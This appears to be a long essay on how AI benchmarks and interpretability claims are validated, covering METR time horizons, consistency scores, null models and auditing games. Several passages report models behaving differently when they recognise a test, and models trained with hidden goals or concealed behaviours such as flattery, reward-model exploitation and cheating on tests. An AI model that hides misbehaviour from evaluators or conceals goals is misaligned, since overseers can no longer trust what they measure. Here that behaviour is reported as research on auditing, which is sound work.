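One way to check whether a benchmark measures the property it names is to compare it with other benchmarks. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for this analysis.

Two safety benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, frequently produced model rankings whose correlation was close to zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as closely as they agreed with each other, so the two labels did not seem to mark separate abilities.

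Desai and colleagues also compared three scoring formats, which were multiple choice, matching an answer key, and grading by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a named property did (0.275 against 0.138).

The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure bias, but its scores may also reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, so a model that has become better at reasoning may appear to have become less biased. Calling BBQ a bias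 benchmark can therefore mislead readers in the same way as the wishful mnemonics that McDermott criticised in program code.

Low agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad, because a property such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Scores on knowledge and reasoning could also rise together because models improved in general, even if the two abilities are distinct. Some benchmarks did match their names. OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, agreed much more closely with other tests of over-refusal than with any group of capability benchmarks.

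### Success once and success every time

Humanity's First Exam consists of 544 prompts that are easy for most people, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer every prompt six times, without tools.

Their main score is the chance that a model gets four tries right on each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in total. If a model answered a prompt correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, were all correct is

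C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *c*. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the four prompts' scores.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved at least one prompt in every family. But their scores for consistent success ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8. Differences between models were also larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency.

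Much of this drop occurs because requiring every try to succeed compounds a small error rate. A model that failed one try in a hundred at random would succeed 16 times in a row only 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶). The score is still useful to someone who needs a long series of correct answers.

"Unreliable" also covers two problems. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts it got right only sometimes. A user can learn to avoid a task that a model always fails, but occasional mistakes are harder to plan for.

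Consistency also varies with the kind of task. The nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent for consistency on families with only text, but 64 to 89 percent on those with images. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. The overall score would therefore mislead someone who uses a model only for text.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary requests. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody tested whether people could get 16 answers right in a row. Individuals answered the original prompts correctly 90.8 percent of the time, even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three people in four could solve. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. The benchmark is good evidence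 that leading models still make mistakes on easy tasks, but it does not show that people are more consistent.

### The time horizon as a fitted curve

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes a model's results as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the model takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

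METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is assumed to be

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same two numbers:

*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

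The formula assumes that success depends only on a task's length and declines along this particular curve. An analysis METR published in March 2026 shows how much the choice of curve matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but had failed some very short tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, and removing them made the curve steeper. Other reasonable curves reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 35 percent.

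The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The time a task takes people may not convert evenly into difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates this relationship from data instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

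### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

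In a January 2026 note, a researcher who helped develop METR's time horizon measure warned against other misreadings of it. A model can't necessarily be trusted with every task shorter than its horizon, because some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more. The horizon also varies by type of work, and was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. METR's human completion times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might do the same work faster.

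By 2026 the best models were reaching the limits of what METR's tasks could measure. METR had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (Time Horizon 1.1, 2026). Even so, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

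METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes measurement as becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. A long time horizon on tasks that software can grade is therefore weak evidence that a model can do research that requires judgement, such as designing evaluations.

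### Tools, judges and models that recognise tests

A score depends on both the model and its set-up. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Staff choose the scaffold using a separate set of tasks, fix failures that seem spurious, and set limits on time and text. People also check whether a model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Another team could reasonably make different choices and get a different time horizon for the same model.

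How much a model may reason before it answers is another such choice. On Humanity's First Exam, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. Less reasoning lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's scores by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. A safety tester measuring the most a model can do should use the best set-up available, while a customer needs results for the set-up they will use.

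Language models often grade the answers too, and a judge might favour models from its own family. Kelly and colleagues at Google used the company's own Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade every model and acknowledged this risk. As a check, they had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers Gemini had marked wrong, and it flagged only about 3 percent as possibly correct. This check could not find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted. Any bias is probably small, because most answers were short and objective and OpenAI's models took the top two places.

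Judges differ more on matters of interpretation. Claude Fable 5.2 classified 39 percent of the failures by Anthropic's models as cases where the model had expressed doubt or offered alternatives, while Gemini 4 Carbon classified 26 percent that way. Under both judges, Anthropic's models hedged more than Google's or OpenAI's, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either percentage.

Evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, can distort results even when the scoring is sound. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10 percent of tasks it believes are real and 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5.5 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls by about two thirds, to 1.9 percent, although the model behaves no better in real use.

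A model might also break a rule because it thinks the situation is fictional, which would distort the measured rate in the other direction. To correct the rate, researchers need to know how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. A model's written comments about being tested are an incomplete guide to how often it recognises tests, as the activation readings from a coding benchmark suggested.

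### What an imperfect score can predict

Defenders of current benchmarks can argue that a score need not measure exactly what its name suggests to be useful. Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that existing evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and reply that this is no longer good enough because people use AI in so many real settings. Their reply is a fair reason to want better tests, but it does not show that the current ones predict nothing.

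Desai and colleagues' results partly support the defence. If knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rank models in much the same order, a buyer can use either to guess which model will do better on the other, even though the labels don't refer to separate abilities. The same argument fails for many safety benchmarks, where a good rank on one test of bias is weak evidence of a good rank on another.

The time horizon is probably the best example of a score that is useful despite being imperfect. METR's researcher considers its rate of growth much more important than any single model's horizon, and that rate has been stable. The horizon doubled about every 196 days on both METR's original tasks and the larger set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more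 than 10 percent. However, a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at that rate of growth it would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by around eight months. This matters little for a trend that covers several years. But the calculation assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks. If the people who timed the harder tasks were also more skilled, the growth rate itself could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

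Forecasts based on the trend have been useful but not exact. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but guessed 24 hours because recent progress had been faster. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

A score can also lose its predictive value as developers respond to it. A METR researcher points out that any task that software can grade can also be used for training, and that companies train heavily on such tasks. Models may then improve faster on the benchmark than on similar work that is harder to grade, so a score that predicted useful outcomes for one generation of models has to be checked again for the next.

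## How to test a description against the system

Benchmark scores, circuits and labelled features depend on the settings researchers choose as well as on the system. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model tracks whether a film review is positive. She could fool herself at almost every stage of the study, and each practice below guards against a particular mistake.

### State the question in advance

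Before looking at any results, the researcher writes down her question, the explanations she will consider and how she will measure error. She might ask whether the model's average activation at layer 8 reveals a review's sentiment, consider only linear probes at that layer, and measure error as the share of new reviews a probe misclassifies.

A researcher who searches several layers and reports only the best one can mistake a chance result for a discovery. If she tested 12 independent layers, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). Real layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent.

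*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such a plan but admits that researchers can still choose the question, the candidate explanations and the error measure to favour the explanation they prefer. Readers can at least see those choices. For example, a researcher who compares only three circuits finds which of the three fits best, but she assumes that the others can be left out.

### Name the finding by what was measured

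A name that implies more than was measured leads people to mistake evidence of one thing for evidence of another. Researchers can catch such names afterwards with the renaming test, but they can also avoid them from the start. The table adapts some examples from Joshi and colleagues.

| What the researchers did | What they can say | What they can't yet say |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a probe that predicts refusals | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
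| Trained a sparse autoencoder | These directions rebuild the activations with few active at once | These are the model's concepts |
| Tested a feature's label on new text | The label predicts when the feature is active | The feature stands for that concept |
| Ablated a circuit | Removing it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | This is where the behaviour comes from |

The entries in the middle column are less interesting, which is probably why people tend to choose the ones on the right. In the film study, the researcher can say that a linear probe decodes sentiment from layer 8, but even that claim needs a comparison to support it.

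### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanner's image, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity, passed a threshold that noise should pass one time in a thousand.

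At that threshold, noise alone should produce about eight false alarms in 8,064 tests. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at much looser thresholds. The correction was already standard in the software, but in the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not made such a correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

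*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They looked for correlations between the sentences' sentiment and the main directions in which the activations varied. Several correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

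Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations in BERT, as it did for the salmon, but the probe may still succeed. Even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, which a probe can learn to tell apart, whereas the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs.

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question. Researchers run the same analysis on it for comparison, so that they don't credit the network's training with a result that comes from the text, the architecture or the tool. Random networks have produced both near-perfect alignments with algorithms and dictionary features that are easy to describe.

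### Earlier controls

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made null models well known in 2018 with a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to most affect a classifier's output. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should. Others, such as guided backpropagation, still traced the outline of the object, much as a simple edge detector would. People had found those maps convincing because the outlines looked right.

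In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed a different worry, that a probe might learn the task by itself. They invented control tasks, in which each word gets a random label, such as 7 for "cat", that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed at such a task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. A probe that scored 97 percent on parts of speech and 93 percent on random labels would have a selectivity of only 4 points.

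Measuring selectivity could reverse a conclusion based on accuracy alone. In ELMo, an early language model, probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but they were much more selective on the second.

### What each null model rules out

A result that beats one null model may fail against another, because each one keeps some features of the original and destroys others.

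| Null model | What it keeps | What a result has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | A pattern found in noise |
| Control task | The network and the identity of each word | Memorising by the probe |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the input text | Information already in the text |
| Random layers on trained word vectors | What the model learned about single words | Information already in the word vectors |
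| One block of layers reset | All other training | An effect that doesn't need that block |
| Random rotation of activations | All distances and angles | A claim about single neurons that any other axes would also support |
| Partly trained network | Early training | A pattern that appears before the ability does |
| Network trained on another task | The effects of training in general | A pattern that any trained network has |

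The easiest null to beat is often the least informative. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations and looks for physical concepts in their activations. Every concept easily beat a null made by shuffling its values across points in space and time. Shuffling removes the smooth variation in the real values, so almost any smooth quantity would have passed. The study therefore compares each result with results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, which also compute smooth functions, and counts it only if it exceeds 95 percent of theirs.

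The right null also depends on the claim. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of people's brain activity. It uses models with random weights to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenization and the fitted readout. That comparison can't show which kind of training text matters, so the study also compares models trained in the same way on stories and on computer code.

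### One probe claim with numbers

Suppose the researcher's probe identifies the sentiment of 84 percent of new reviews, half of which are positive. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the probe seems to have gained 34 points. She then gives the network random weights, trains a new probe on its activations, and repeats this 20 times with different random weights. The 20 probes score between 71 and 79 percent, with an average of 75. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the one in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*:

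*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

None of the random networks reached 84 percent, so *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the real network would do so one time in 21.

This is the smallest p-value that 20 random networks can produce. It would be the same if the real probe had scored 99 percent, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. To get the effect size, subtract the random networks' average from the real probe's score, which gives 84 − 75 = 9 points instead of 34. If the researcher had tested 12 layers and corrected for this by dividing the threshold of 0.05 by 12, she would have needed at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

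The real experiments each compared the trained BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

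A third test examined claims that language models contain a map of the world. Word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the latitude and longitude of places, and about 38 percent after passing through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than random ones at first, but by the end the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The model seems to learn some geography beyond its word vectors, but comparing it with guessing would overstate how much.

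Other findings hold up better when compared with untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the raw numbers of a model's activations. On its scale, where 0.5 is chance, the trained version of one Qwen model scored 0.801 and an untrained version scored 0.608. None of 175 candidate features reached the study's threshold of 0.75 in the untrained Qwen or Gemma model, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral model. The study used only one random seed, so no single comparison could give a *p*-value below one half. The size of the gap in three models is better evidence than any *p*-value from this design.

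### Look for a rival that fits as well

Null models test whether a result depends on the trained network at all. They do not test whether a different explanation of that network would work equally well, so researchers who use only null models may mistake the first explanation they find for the only one. To look for alternatives, they can search again with a penalty for reusing the same components, as Chen and colleagues did with circuits in GPT-2, or try to prove a competing account.

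Testing a description on new data can also reveal a competing description. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2021 study of single neurons in BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but when the researchers used a different collection of text, the same neuron responded to sentences with a different theme. Someone who had seen only one collection could plausibly have labeled the neuron with that collection's theme.

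For the film reviews, the obvious alternative explanation is that layer 8 contains a rough count of pleasant and unpleasant words. The two explanations predict different probe results for "not bad at all" and "a wonderful cure for insomnia". If the probe gets such reviews wrong, the word count is the better explanation, however much the probe outperformed the random networks.

### Predict interventions before running them

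People can usually think of an explanation that fits results they already have. Making a prediction before they see the results shows whether they could have learned something new from the explanation.

Testing a description may require little, as a case in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows. While explaining a piece of code, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", so the model may have relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. If so, neutral names should remove the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

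The investigator had found this explanation by running 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, some designed to refute competing explanations. Karvonen and colleagues still rely only on the measured effect of each change to a prompt, because many of the investigator's written explanations are probably partly wrong.

A prediction also has to be specific. The prediction that changing layer 8 will affect the model's answers is nearly certain to come true, because almost any change to the model would affect them. A more specific prediction is that replacing the activation with one from a negative review will turn most favourable summaries unfavourable, and that a random change of the same size will not. This prediction could easily turn out to be false.

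### Confirm with a method that shares no parts

Agreement between two tests is weak evidence if both depend on the same component, because a fault in that component can make them agree. Suppose the researcher uses her probe to find a direction for sentiment and then steers the model along it. Steering adds causal evidence, but both tests depend on the labelled reviews used to train the probe. If the positive reviews in her sample were also longer, the direction may represent length instead of sentiment, and she may have steered the model by length.

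Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readings of their natural language autoencoders in several ways, some more independent of the tool than others. When they edited an explanation and turned it back into an activation, they used the reconstructor that had been trained alongside the tool under test. Changing a word in the prompt and searching the training data do not involve the tool. The mistranslated training examples they found for the language-switching fault are therefore stronger confirmation than a successful edit would have been.

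### Report every explanation that survives

If several explanations remain, a report that names only one presents a chance result of the search as a fact about the network. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows the uncertainty that such a report leaves out. Suppose someone initially assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four possible circuits in the earlier network, where *A* and *B* each copy the input. Observing the network's output rules out one circuit and raises the probability of each of the other three to one third. A million further observations of the output would not change those probabilities.

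The researcher's report on film reviews might read, "A linear probe decodes sentiment from layer 8 with 84 percent accuracy, 9 points above the average for 20 random networks. The result holds for English film reviews. It does not show whether the probe detects a representation of the reviewer's opinion or a count of emotional words, and we have not tested whether the model uses this information." A reader could act on this, and another researcher would know which experiment to try next.

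### Tests with known answers

All these practices test one description at a time. Researchers can also test the tool itself on a system they already understand.

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know what each of its 3,510 transistors does. Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped only one of the games from starting. These transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, which that game happened to need and the others did not. The experiments were sound, but a neuroscientist who found cells like these might have wrongly called them Donkey Kong cells.

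In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues built a test that uses a neural network instead of a microprocessor. Their tool, Tracr, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. But compiled networks are unusually tidy because the compiler gives each variable its own place, and this probably makes the test too easy. The game network that GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand was also much easier to read than trained ones.

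Researchers train a real language model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal, and then see whether auditors who haven't been told the flaw can find it. They call the model a model organism and the test an auditing game. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the model's hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. A team can audit the same model only once, because afterward its members know the flaw.

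In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each test afresh. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

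With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most helpful tools had a second model write many varied prompts, such as the openings of documents for the target to complete. These tools raised success to 58.0 percent without examining the network's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models. On the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents describing them, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

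The agent was part of the trouble, and a better auditor might get more from the same tools. The agent sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, when a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

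### Why success may not transfer

A planted flaw can be easy to find because of how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, all the versions showed it about equally often. Four tools that read or steer activations still did much better on some versions than others.

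Working the quirk into data from the model's original training was the most realistic method, and it often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the type of model, so researchers cannot simply correct a benchmark for how its models were trained. These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

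Karvonen and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help predict behaviour that nobody planted in the model. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming the inputs of randomNum, and asked whether the change would greatly alter the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions for either of the two target models. In further tests on Gemma, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

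A likely reason is that a planted flaw looks out of place. If a model with a secret word has that word active during an unrelated conversation, an auditor can spot it because nothing in the prompt explains it. But the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other possible causes. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered.

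The predictors could not run experiments on the model, since that would have given them the answer, so the result does not count against using the tools to intervene on a model. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could have done. Still, the result weakens the case for using these tools to explain why a model did something on a particular occasion.

### Cost and exploratory work

One objection to these tests is that they cost too much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many null models need no training and that some take a single run of the network or less. That is convincing for probes, which take little computation to train. It is less convincing for a replacement model with 10 million features, which researchers would have to train again for every random network. In such cases they may have to settle for one or two random networks and report the size of the gap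 without a *p*-value. Testing predictions can be cheap. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

Strict procedures could also discourage exploration. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world. The objection is fair, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers don't need a null model to browse features and notice something odd, but they do need the tests once they report it in a paper as a fact about the model.

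### Usefulness as the judge

A more radical objection is that researchers should ask whether a description is useful instead of whether it is faithful. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers that more than a decade of trying to reverse-engineer networks has produced almost nothing of practical value. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough to understand must leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies. He would rather study patterns across many neurons and use them to change a model's behaviour directly.

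*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this record, pointing out that Zeiler and Fergus used an interpretability method to find a better image classifier in 2013, and that later discoveries about the insides of networks led to better designs. These successes mostly improved the networks' performance rather than their safety.

Google DeepMind's team reached a milder version of Hendrycks's conclusion after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, describes the move away from complete reverse-engineering. The team had improved its autoencoders' reconstruction scores without learning what better scores were useful for. It learned more from concrete tasks, such as testing whether probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected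 that they would, but they mostly did not.

The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. In its main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of some safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The team concludes that an incomplete understanding of the model was enough to fix a flawed evaluation.

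Usefulness is a good standard for deciding what to work on, but claims of usefulness need controls as much as claims of faithfulness do. Subtracting a random direction might also make a model misbehave, and Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 reports steering with random directions as a control. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues tested a tool that steered models along a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers. Agents found the planted behaviour in 22.3 percent of runs with this tool and 35.5 percent without it. Had they not measured the baseline, the tool might have seemed modestly useful. Models steered towards "honesty" often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false confessions.

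*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* provides one such control by advising researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to build something new only when those fail. Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar check to four discoveries credited to natural language autoencoders, including the cause of the language switching. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without revealing the cause, and asked for five guesses at it. For each behaviour, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. People who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and a guess still has to be checked. But before crediting a tool with a discovery, researchers should find out whether someone without it would have thought of the same thing.
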